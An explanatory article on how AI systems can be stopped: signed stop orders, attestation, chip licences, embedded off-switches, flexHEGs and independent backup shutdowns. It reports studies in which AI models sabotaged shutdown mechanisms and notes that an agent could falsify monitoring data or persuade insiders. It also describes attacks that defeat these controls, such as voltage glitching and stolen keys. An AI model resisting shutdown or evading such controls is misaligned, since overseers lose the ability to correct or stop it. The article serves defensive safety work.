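# Cryptographic Keys, GPU Hardware and Backup Shutdown Mechanisms in AI Safety

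## What keys, chips and shutdown switches do in AI safety

Many of the controls that engineers use or propose for AI systems rely on cryptographic keys and the chips that check them. The keys are secret numbers that let a machine tell a genuine instruction from a forgery. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that train and run large AI models. A backup shutdown mechanism is a second way to stop an AI system when the ordinary way has failed or is under an attacker's control.

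These parts depend on one another to carry out a stop order. Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a language model connected to a program that carries out the model's instructions with software tools. An operator notices the agent copying customer files unrelated to its task and orders it to stop. The operator's computer signs the order with a secret key. Management software, which starts and ends jobs across the company's machines, checks the signature and passes the order to the right server. The server ends the program, the GPUs go idle, and the operator receives confirmation that the job has stopped.

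Each link can fail while the others work. If nobody checks who sent an order, anyone can send one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, recounts the case of an agent that obeyed an outsider who had given himself the same display name as its owner. At his word, the agent wiped its files, gave up its administrator rights and shut down. If the check exists but a thief has copied the key, the thief's orders will pass. The harm depends on what the key can sign. A thief whose key signs only stop orders can cause an unwanted halt, while a thief with an authorisation key, which permits a chip or system to keep running, can keep a dangerous one running.

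Trouble in the management software is harder to see, because software under an attacker's control can discard a valid order and still report that the job has stopped. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on cutting the electricity to AI systems, adds that an agent could feed its operators falsified monitoring data, in which case nobody gives the order. If someone has altered a device's firmware, the low-level software that runs it, the device may also acknowledge the command and keep computing. A signature that proves who sent an order doesn't show whether the machine obeyed it.

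### Keys, signatures and replay

A signing key is the private half of a pair of mathematically related keys. The owner keeps it secret and gives the public half to everyone. In a toy version of RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s that is still widely used, the public key might be the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key 7. To sign the message "4", the owner raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key by raising 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to 5 in transit, the check would have failed.

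An attacker can work out the 7 here by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, far larger than any such number anyone has publicly factored. Real systems also sign a short digest of the message. The public key can be stored safely in millions of chips, as long as nobody replaces it. The private key is only a number, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

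A valid signature also stays valid, so an eavesdropper can reuse a signed message. Suppose an eavesdropper records Monday's signed message to resume job 12. If the operator stops job 12 on Friday, the eavesdropper can send Monday's message again, and the signature will still check out. The usual defence against this replay is a nonce, a number used once. The server sends out a fresh number, say 80417, and accepts only an order whose signed text includes it. Nonces also show that a machine's report on its own condition is new. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, puts the nonce inside the report so that an old clean report cannot pass as current.

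Organisations keep important private keys in hardware security modules (HSMs) to prevent them from being copied. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines an HSM as a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and does the cryptographic processing itself. The operator's laptop sends the stop order to the module and gets a signature back, but the key never leaves the module. Malware on the laptop therefore cannot steal the key. It can still submit its own orders for signature, but only while it remains there.

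Quorum signing requires several independent parties to act together to produce a valid signature. If any two of three holders can sign, a thief who steals one holder's key can't produce a valid signature with it alone, and the other two can still sign when one is away. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, mentions such an arrangement for licences, the signed messages that would let a chip run for a limited time or number of operations. Governments and companies might have to agree before a chip received one. Which message needs the quorum matters greatly when two of the three holders are unreachable, because a system that needs a signed order to stop will keep running, while one that needs signed permission to continue will stop.

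### Why anyone should believe a chip

A chip that checks signatures is useful only if its checking code is genuine. Secure boot addresses this at start-up by allowing the device to run only firmware that an approved party has signed. CNAS gives the example of the iPhone, whose security hardware allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) traced a similar process in Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. A small security processor starts early, verifies Nvidia's signature on the control firmware and only then launches it.

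The root of trust is the part of a system that all other security checks rely on and that none of them can check. In a simple device, this might be start-up code fixed in the silicon, which verifies the firmware, which in turn verifies the driver. NIST's *roots of trust* entry uses the phrase "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". A flaw in the root of trust undermines every check that relies on it, and if the code is permanent, the maker cannot patch chips it has already sold.

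Someone far from a device cannot see whether secure boot ran on it. Attestation addresses this by having the device send a signed report that proves what it is and what software it runs. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* defines three roles: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a relying party acts on the result. For example, a bank's server might refuse to transact with a machine that is not in a known good state. The H100 signs its report with a key that traces back to an identity burned into the chip at manufacture. The scheme depends on keeping such keys secret, because anyone who extracts one can sign a report that a machine is in a good state, whatever its actual condition.

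A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. For example, a hospital could process patient records on a rented GPU without the cloud company being able to read them. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's design protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so whoever controls the host machine can deny service at any time. An operator who wants to stop a protected job can therefore always do so by cutting off its resources, but a distant regulator has no assurance that a shutdown order sent through the same host will arrive.

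### Where a system can be stopped, and by whom

An AI service runs on many machines under several owners, and it cannot be shut off at a single point, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt a running agent. Colgan and colleagues rank the options, placing disconnection from the electrical grid last because it is the most costly and least precise. Commercial products fall near the other end of that ranking. Axios describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft division that can halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other services). The table combines these accounts.

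| Level | Who usually controls it | What a stop there can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Model provider or the firm selling the service | The same user or agent working through another account |
| Agent process | The firm deploying the agent, or its cloud operator | A restart elsewhere; instructions already sent to other services |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them: deployer, cloud provider, outside service | Credentials that no human knows the agent holds |
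| Server | Cloud or data-centre operator; model provider for the model's own servers | Copies on machines outside that operator's control |
| Chip | Its owner; under licensing proposals, also the maker or a regulator | Chips without the mechanism |
| Building power | Data-centre operator, utility, grid operator | On-site backup power; copies in other buildings |

The agent process is a better target for shutdown than it may seem. Perez points out that a model only emits requests, which the program around it turns into actions. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it whatever the model produces. Revoking credentials is less straightforward. In the scheme that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out, revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. The revocation takes effect at an outside service only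 when that service is notified or the credential expires, so much of the protection comes from short expiry times.

Every level also offers narrow and broad stops. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches* (2026), contrast disconnecting one chip with disconnecting an entire data centre, and warn that broader action causes more collateral disruption. Whoever chooses the switch therefore needs to know where the incident originates. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward, technically, when the systems are confined to data centres. That condition is important because, as Colgan and colleagues observe, running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places where a copy could run are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the places that could have produced it. Stopping a system at any level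 also cannot recall messages or payments that have already gone out.

### Commands, silence and shared faults

A kill switch stops a system when it receives a command. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) takes the idea from industrial control, where the mechanism for halting a process is outside the process and does not depend on it. The red button beside an escalator is a simple example.

A dead man's switch stops a system when permission to continue fails to arrive. Chip licences would build this principle into hardware. Railways used a similar rule. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez quotes, a driver who ran over a warning detonator had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. OpenAI's present procedure for its own agents is somewhat similar. According to Axios, responders must pause suspicious activity unless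 they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

An attacker who can block messages can defeat a kill switch, because the shutdown command never arrives. Blocking messages triggers a dead man's switch, which shuts the system down when permission stops arriving. To defeat it, the attacker has to forge permission by stealing the authorisation key or compromising the chip that checks it. However, a broken cable or a lost key also shuts down systems that were working properly.

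In a fail-safe design, a fault or loss of signal leaves the system in a safe state. In many process plants, for example, valves and controls move to a safe position when power fails. The safe state is not always obvious, however. Abruptly halting a chemical reactor can release the gas that the shutdown was supposed to contain, and abruptly halting an AI system that schedules hospital care or balances a power grid could also be unsafe. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez notes, does not define one.

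A backup adds little if the same fault or attack can defeat both it and the main control, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a company might give its backup switch a separate server, cable and team, but have it accept orders signed with the same key as the main switch. Anyone who stole that key could compromise both switches. The value of a backup depends largely on how many such links it shares with the main switch.

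### Three adversaries

An outside thief has no lawful access and works remotely, by breaking into networks or tricking staff. The thief wants to copy a key, or to capture a signed message and reuse it. HSMs, quorum signing and nonces protect against these attacks fairly directly.

An insider or a chip's owner has physical access to the hardware, along with time and privacy. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for Nvidia's TEE includes an attacker who controls the host, intercepts traffic between processor and GPU, rewrites firmware or removes the GPU from its slot. It excludes one who opens the chip package to probe the inside. In December 2024, CNAS wrote that the H100's protections could not withstand adversaries with physical access, whether employees of an American laboratory or foreign holders of smuggled chips. The two accounts are compatible because a threat model lists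 what a design is supposed to resist, while CNAS was judging what it would resist in practice. Tamper-evident enclosures can help by showing afterwards that somebody opened the device, and tamper-responsive ones by disabling it or erasing its keys during the attempt. But an owner who wants the chip to keep running can defeat a simple kill switch without a laboratory, by unplugging the cable that carries the shutdown order.

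The AI system is the unusual case because it sits inside the chain. It may hold credentials, write code that runs on the management servers and talk to the people who would order the stop. Colgan and colleagues stress that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce those people, deliberately making several safeguards fail together. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when that instruction was moved into the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that rank above a user's requests. These situations were contrived, and the rate of resistance was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, benign ones. Even the lower rate is enough to justify Perez's conclusion that a stop must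 rely on controls the agent cannot alter, and that orders must be checked independently of the agent.

A defence against one adversary may do nothing against another. For example, a hand-operated breaker in a locked room is a strong control against software but useless against the building's owner. Adversaries can also work together, since an AI system that cannot act physically may find an insider to act for it.

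### Kinds of evidence

Claims about these controls rest on different kinds of evidence. A paper design can show that a mechanism would work if built as drawn, and engineering analysis can show which parts must be independent of each other. Inspection is needed to establish whether the chips on sale contain those parts. Laboratory attacks show that a defence can fail, and at what cost, but not how often it fails elsewhere. Records of stolen keys and failed emergency systems come from ordinary operation, but are biased towards failures that somebody noticed. Actual AI shutdowns test the people as well as the machinery, while field trials show whether a particular check works on real chips outside the laboratory. Who should hold the switch is a question of judgement, and the evidence consists of what experts and lawmakers have proposed and why.

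## Designs on paper for chips that need permission to run

An AI chip that stops working unless someone keeps renewing its permission is a hardware dead man's switch. Researchers published several designs for such a chip in 2024 and 2025. They differ mainly in whether the permission check runs in the chip's existing firmware, in thousands of small circuits spread across the silicon, or in a separate processor between the chip and the outside world.

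### Operating licences and a firmware version

The later designs all cite CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which proposed operating licences for AI chips. American export controls restrict who may buy the most powerful chips, but they do little once a chip has been smuggled. CNAS wanted a small security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would let the chip run only with up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. A smuggled chip would stop when its licence ran out. Owners also could not put off a security fix, because the module would block any chip still running the vulnerable firmware.

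*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty hardware controls, mentions a similar product already on sale, Intel On Demand, which locks and unlocks features of Intel's hardware. People would have a stronger motive to defeat an operating licence than a commercial lock, because they could gain a data centre full of chips that no government would let them buy, rather than just save a fee. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden their existing security features against such attackers, and suggested that a firmware update could deliver an early version of the mechanism in the meantime.

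Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out what that early version would need. The licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its authorisation key. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

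After secure boot, the firmware checks the chip's memory for a valid licence. The chip number on the licence must match the chip, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be reasonable, and the signature must verify against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. The firmware then records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computation.

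Chips on sale may already have the hardware for this design, which needs firmware verification, rollback protection (which prevents the chip from loading an older version of its firmware) and some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot with rollback protection. Since rollback protection needs protected memory to hold the lowest permitted version number, Petrie infers that the H100 has all three. The amount of free protected memory is not public, but Petrie guesses that it is tens or hundreds of bits, each of which the chip can set only once. If every licence used one bit, 100 bits would last just under two years with weekly licences. They would last eight years with monthly licences, but a regulator who stopped issuing licences might then have to wait a month for the chip to halt.

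Putting the check in firmware also means that anyone who can sign firmware can remove the check. A thief could therefore steal the manufacturer's signing key instead of the regulator's authorisation key, or bribe an employee to add a back door. A flaw in a genuine release is nearly as useful to a thief, because chips that have not installed the fix can keep running the flawed version. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common attack on secure boot, a physical one in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the instant it checks the signature. On a chip without protection against such glitches, the signature check can wrongly pass.

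Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that a sturdier version would take six. The firmware would only have to count cycles, which is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because those had to distinguish mining from other work.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware design has one check, so an attacker needs to defeat only one check. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building thousands of small "security blocks" into the silicon instead. Each block performs some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, and performs it only while it has permission. A single block works like this:

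1. The chip powers on. The block's usage allowance starts at zero, so the operation it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, here a random number of 128 bits. The chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, who might be a regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with the authorisation key and returns the result, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuits, and checks that the licence matches the nonce it issued.
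5. If both are right, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation then subtracts one. At zero the block halts until another licence arrives.

Another part of the chip gathers the nonces and distributes the licences. It has to work before the chip has permission to run, but it needs little protection, because each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted.

Petrie chose a dead man's switch because the chip might be in an unknown place, shielded and offline, where an "off" signal would never reach it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues conclude that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, since an owner can block any stop signal.

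Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt lawful users, and satellite links or couriers carrying storage drives as a fallback. Withholding the next licence could therefore take days to stop a chip, which is far too slow for an operator who has just noticed an agent copying customer files.

Cutting the power makes the same mechanism work much faster. The allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so anyone who can interrupt the building's supply, including its backup power, can lock every chip until the authoriser agrees to a restart. The firmware design is weaker on this point because its chips lose only the rest of their current allowance at power-off and can start again on any unused licence in memory.

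Petrie makes each block do part of the chip's work, because blocks that only raised an alarm would be easy to bypass. In the simplest example, a block routes packets of data, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. An attacker who cuts out the block also loses the routing, and the computation goes wrong. To use the chip, the attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working parts beside them. On a chip with 10,000 blocks, an attack that succeeded on 99% of them would still leave about 100 locked. Editing the circuits one at a time is also hard on recent chips. Focused ion beam tools can cut and rewire finished circuits, but most can't resolve features that small.

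This reverses the usual position in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once, but only if the attacker must defeat the blocks one by one. A mistake in the shared design, or a stolen authorisation key, would let an attacker bypass all 10,000 at once. Auditors would also have to confirm that the chip can't do useful work without the blocks, since an attacker could rewrite a program to use only the unguarded parts.

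#### What the blocks would cost

Most of a block's transistors go into checking signatures. Engineers have built compact circuits for ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

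The calculation equates a share of the transistors with a share of the chip's area, and it leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences around the chip. Ansari also doubts the figure of 40,000 transistors per block. Designers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that protection against glitches and eavesdropping takes a good deal of extra circuitry, and a block that size seems to have little room for it. Blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5% of the chip, so the objection hardly affects the cost estimate. It is more serious for security, because it suggests that the block in the paper is not yet well defended.

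#### No secret on the chip

An attacker who opened a block and photographed every transistor would find only the public key, which is no help in forging a licence. The block therefore holds no secret that could leak through a side channel, meaning an indirect clue such as the power a circuit draws as it computes.

Petrie would wire the public key into the pattern that the factory prints on the silicon, so that nobody could swap it. But nobody could then change the key on chips already made, so a thief who stole the authorisation key could license those chips indefinitely. The proposed remedies are to require several parties to sign together, to keep their keys in HSMs, and to give each batch of chips a different key so that one theft exposes only one batch. Another risk is that destroying every copy of the authorisation key would leave the chips permanently disabled.

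#### Why the blocks should differ

Ten thousand identical blocks would share every flaw in their design. A quantum computer might one day break ECDSA, or the random-number generators might be predictable. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block on each chip. Some would replace the random number with the block's identity number and a counter, which needs about 2,000 write-once memory bits for five years of daily licences. Others would replace public-key signatures with AES-256, an encryption method that uses one secret key shared by the block and the authoriser. An attacker could extract that key, so every block needs a different one.

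The most unusual type uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 random bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the authoriser replies with the bits at those positions. With monthly licences and some allowance for restarts, five years would take about 100 licences and reveal at most 5,000 bits, half the secret. Petrie reasons that an eavesdropper would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the other 25. Trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations would take about a year at one guess a second.

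That estimate overstates the design's security if the attacker can get a new request for each guess. The attacker then has a three-quarters chance of either knowing or correctly guessing each bit, so the chance of getting all fifty right is about 1 in 1.8 million. With the one-second delays that the paper proposes, an attacker could expect to succeed in three to six weeks. This is a minor flaw in one variant, and a larger secret would fix it.

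The two licensing designs answer the same attacks in different ways:

| Attack | Licence check in firmware | Blocks in the silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Using a licence twice | Protected memory records the highest licence number used | Each licence answers one nonce |
| Using one licence on many chips | The licence names one chip | Each block issues its own nonce |
| Hoarding licences for later | The regulator asks for attested proof of use before issuing more | A licence cannot exist before the block issues its nonce |
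| Loading altered or old firmware | Secure boot and rollback protection | The check does not run in firmware |
| Disturbing the voltage during a check | Depends on protections already in the chip | Thousands of separate checks at random times, with glitch detectors |
| Stealing the authorisation key | Several regulators sign each licence | Several parties sign; batches have different keys |

### Guarantees that go beyond on and off

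A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let a chip's owner prove how the chip has been used, or bind it to rules about future use. One rule might forbid training runs above a certain size unless several governments approve. The same hardware could also enforce an operating licence. David Dalrymple, one of Petrie's co-authors, originated the idea, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the reports on it.

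The device has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the AI chip and checks that its work follows the rules. It can issue a signed certificate that the work complied, without revealing the developer's code or data, and it can block work that does not comply. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be public so that rival governments can search it for back doors. The secure enclosure is a sealed housing that protects the guarantee processor and the AI chip from tampering.

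A guarantee processor that only took readings from the side would be vulnerable to falsified readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. It handles the actual traffic and can cut it off. It also needs little knowledge of the chip's internals, which helps when several companies make chips and none wants to publish its designs. The network interface controller, which connects a chip to the rest of the data centre, is a promising place for the interlock because other firms can already substitute their own controllers. But the controller carries traffic between servers, so an interlock there might not be enough on its own to stop a model small enough to run inside one server.

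The interlock also has to keep up with the chip's data traffic. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring chips over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations, or 67.5 trillion operations a second in total, which is around 3% of the chip's computing capacity. Protecting all the traffic to the chip's memory would take about 11%. These estimates cover the arithmetic of encryption but give little indication of the delay it would add. Ansari regards the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor as an open engineering question.

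#### Who can change the rules

The rules would need to change as AI does, so the guarantee processor accepts updates, but only if enough signers approve them. If the threshold is five of seven governments, the processor computes a digest of the new firmware, counts the valid signatures from different governments on its list, and installs the update if there are at least five. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones. An update can also change the list of signers or the threshold, so five governments could remove the other two.

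Owners might not install an update they dislike. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose an operating licence that specifies the oldest version of the rules still allowed. A device with older rules, or without a current licence, stops. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but mean more work for everybody.

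The arrangement also gives the signers power over everyone's chips. If renewing licences takes five of seven governments and three refuse, lawful users can't run their chips either. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline set of permissions that nobody can revoke, which they liken to a bill of rights. It could include the right to run small clusters or particular approved models. This would leave a gap in a backup shutdown, because an escaped model that needed only a few chips might be able to run on a permitted small cluster. Since nobody could force owners to update the baseline, a loophole in it could last as long as the hardware.

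Dalrymple's original, more ambitious plan was for the chips to enforce international rules entirely by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably out of reach, at least for early versions. A chip searching for software vulnerabilities does the same computation whether its user means to repair them or exploit them. The plan also required almost perfect software and tamper protection, which nobody could reasonably assume in a technology with no record of use. Early versions would therefore need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of where the chips are.

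#### Evidence of tampering, or a response to it

Tamper evidence is enough when the owner promises only to report truthfully what the chips have done. If inspectors find a broken seal, they know not to rely on the reports. Seals and security cameras of the kind that already monitor nuclear material could supply much of this evidence, if inspectors can visit before tampering leads to harm.

A seal that only shows tampering cannot enforce an agreement that chips will stop when their licences lapse. If the owner breaks the seal and trains a model over the winter, inspectors who find the damage in spring are too late to prevent the training. The enclosure has to detect the intrusion and disable the chip before the intruder reaches the part that checks licences. A backup shutdown needs this protection wherever the chip's owner might be the adversary.

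Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to build a tamper alarm that disables the chip. A fine conducting mesh in the walls of the enclosure changes its electrical resistance when someone cuts it. The alarm could then discharge capacitors through the chip, or permanently alter thousands of tiny switches in the silicon so that the chip no longer works. A more experimental option is to ignite a thin layer of reactive material on the chip's surface. The sensors need a battery, because an attacker could otherwise unplug the device before tampering with it. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the alarm separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely and destroy chips.

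Small secure computers for banks and governments already use such enclosures, but AI chips are harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure's walls. Data centres also need to repair their equipment, and if an enclosure can never be reopened, one failed part means losing everything inside. A false alarm would destroy a working chip. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures on the market, although they cannot say how much each would cost to break. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, also lists strong tamper protection among the unsolved problems.

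### How long replacement would take

A lock built into new chips would not affect chips already made. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development, counting from when manufacturers begin serious work.

The paper estimates that adding the changes to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, but calls this a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. Older chips would then stay useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new generation went on sale. That range comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how quickly new Nvidia chips overtake older ones in total computing power. Together, the two periods add up to between 3.7 and 7.9 years. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, older chips would stop being useful at the frontier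 between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

The second part assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slows, old chips will remain a large share of the total for longer. The estimate also covers only frontier development, but a chip too old for a frontier training run could still run a copy of a dangerous model. Ansari adds that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, and that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. Unlocked older chips would therefore be capable of more by the time the new chips dominated frontier development than they are now.

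Adding a flexHEG to existing types of chip could be quicker than building one in. Petrie and Aarne think an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, and that data centres could have it in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. It would probably be less secure than a built-in one, because an attacker can more easily separate an added part from the chip it guards.

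### Objections from hardware security

The most detailed doubts about these mechanisms come from researchers who want something like them to succeed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on published work and 18 expert interviews, and concludes that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. One co-author, Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organisation, has written widely on governing AI through computing hardware.

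Part of Baker and colleagues' case is that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly got past the hardware protections of large companies. In 2020, for instance, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high certification. Some protections have improved, and breaking the secure boot on a fully updated iPhone is much harder than it was in the early 2010s. But Baker and colleagues found that chip companies seldom hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products. They also note that Nvidia's GPUs use a general-purpose management processor for work that the experts they interviewed would give to a separate, simpler security processor.

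Other problems would remain even if the companies improved. Customers pay for speed, and security checks can slow a chip or delay its release. The government relying on a lock may not trust the firms that designed and made it, or the people who run the data center where it operates. The most serious problem is that a flaw in the silicon usually can't be fixed without replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They expect that, without a very large effort, on-chip mechanisms would have unfixable design flaws, especially if they were complicated.

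This argument is stronger against flexHEGs than against embedded off-switches, because a guarantee processor that interprets changing rules about training runs has far more room for mistakes than a block that checks a signature and counts down. The blocks are harder to correct, though, because their logic is fixed in the silicon, while much of a flexHEG can be updated. According to Ansari, a single guarantee processor is easier to enclose against physical attacks but is a single point of failure, while the blocks have no protective enclosure but an attacker would have to defeat many of them.

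Baker and colleagues would rather do much of the checking with separate devices, such as taps on network cables and meters on power lines. Engineers could make these simple and replace them cheaply, and data centres could attach them to chips they already own. But most of these devices only report what the chips are doing, so someone else would have to stop the chips. Baker and colleagues also point out that locks restrict only the chips that have them. A government would still need other means, such as satellite images, to find factories making unlocked chips, and perhaps older clusters.

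Their paper also describes a milder form of licensing that gives no foreign government a veto. A country's own designated chips would approve its licence requests, while the other side monitored every approval. This would address some of the political objections to remote disablement, but outsiders could no longer shut the chips down, because the country could keep licensing itself.

Ansari does not require perfect protection and divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly use software tricks, which good secure boot can largely prevent. Well-funded criminals or other groups could disturb voltages or measure power use on selected chips. States could cut into the silicon itself, but doing this thousands of times would be impractical, so the greater danger is that a state plants a back door in a whole production run at the factory. On this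 view, a lock is useful if it makes cheating more expensive than complying for the first two groups and leaves traces when a state cheats. That standard is reasonable for a treaty, where discovery brings consequences, but less reassuring for an emergency shutdown, where a few hundred unlocked chips might be enough to keep a dangerous system running.

### What exists so far

A paper design can show that thousands of checks would take up little of the chip, and that a nonce can prevent replay without storing a record of old licences. Anyone can follow this reasoning and correct it. But a paper design can't show whether the chip would resist a real attacker, because that depends on details that don't exist until somebody builds it, such as how close two wires run or how a circuit behaves when its voltage drops for a few billionths of a second.

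Nobody had published a working version of these designs by April 2026. Ansari sorted the twenty mechanisms into four levels of readiness and placed embedded off-switches, flexHEGs and hardware-enforced licensing in the third, "requires R&D", which covers plausible ideas without working prototypes. The lowest level, "speculative", included schemes that would need cryptographic approval from several parties before a training run could start. The ratings are based on published work, so they could miss a prototype that a company or government has kept secret.

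Researchers have built some related tools that provide evidence about what a chip has done but cannot stop it from running. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use, and Baker and colleagues cite open-source software that produces a limited certificate of how a developer trained a model.

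## Engineering analysis of an independent backup shutdown

Until chips with built-in locks are available, a backup shutdown for an AI data centre has to use parts already on sale, such as circuit breakers, timers and separate cables. Refineries and chemical plants have long used such parts to stop a process when its ordinary controls fail. Their engineers have worked out what makes a backup independent and how much protection is lost when it is not independent.

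### How a process plant separates its backup

Suppose a controller keeps a chemical tank half full by reading a level sensor and adjusting the inlet valve. If the sensor sticks, the controller will go on filling the tank until it overflows. A backup that reads the same sensor will get the same wrong level, and one that closes the same valve will fail if the valve has jammed. The backup therefore needs its own sensor, its own valve and its own logic to connect them.

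The International Electrotechnical Commission sets out the rules in two standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants. The first edition of IEC 61511, IEC (2003), which a 2016 edition replaced, requires ordinary controls to be separate from the safety system unless they meet the safety standard themselves. Designers may not assume that ordinary controls reduce a risk by a factor of ten or more, partly because a fault in those controls may have started the emergency.

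The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, describes how this separation has weakened. Older plants often bought the two systems from different suppliers and ran them on separate networks. Newer plants increasingly connect both to one network, and some let engineers change both from one workstation. The guidance warns that greater integration increases cyber risk and that one team may design and maintain both systems.

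The backup's safe action is usually to remove power. Electricity or compressed air holds a shut-off valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the backup orders it to, if a cable breaks or if the air supply fails. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends this principle for actuators, the valves and switches that carry out a stop. Actuators are often the least reliable part of the backup. IEC also requires a manual control, such as a push button, that operates the valves without going through the backup's logic. Once the process has stopped, it must normally stay stopped until somebody resets it.

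A backup can be broken for years without anyone noticing, because it normally does nothing. Suppose a hidden fault develops once in 50 years on average. If engineers test the backup every year and repair any faults they find, the chance that it is broken rises from zero just after a test to about 2% just before the next one, an average of 1%. Monthly tests would reduce the average to about 0.08%. Real tests miss some faults, according to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, because engineers can't test every component while the plant is running, and testing some components would destroy them. A data centre has a similar problem if its staff test the shutdown signal every month but never open the breaker.

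### The arithmetic of shared failures

If the main shutdown and the backup each fail in 1 of 100 emergencies, and their failures are independent, both will fail in 1 of 10,000 emergencies (1/100 × 1/100).

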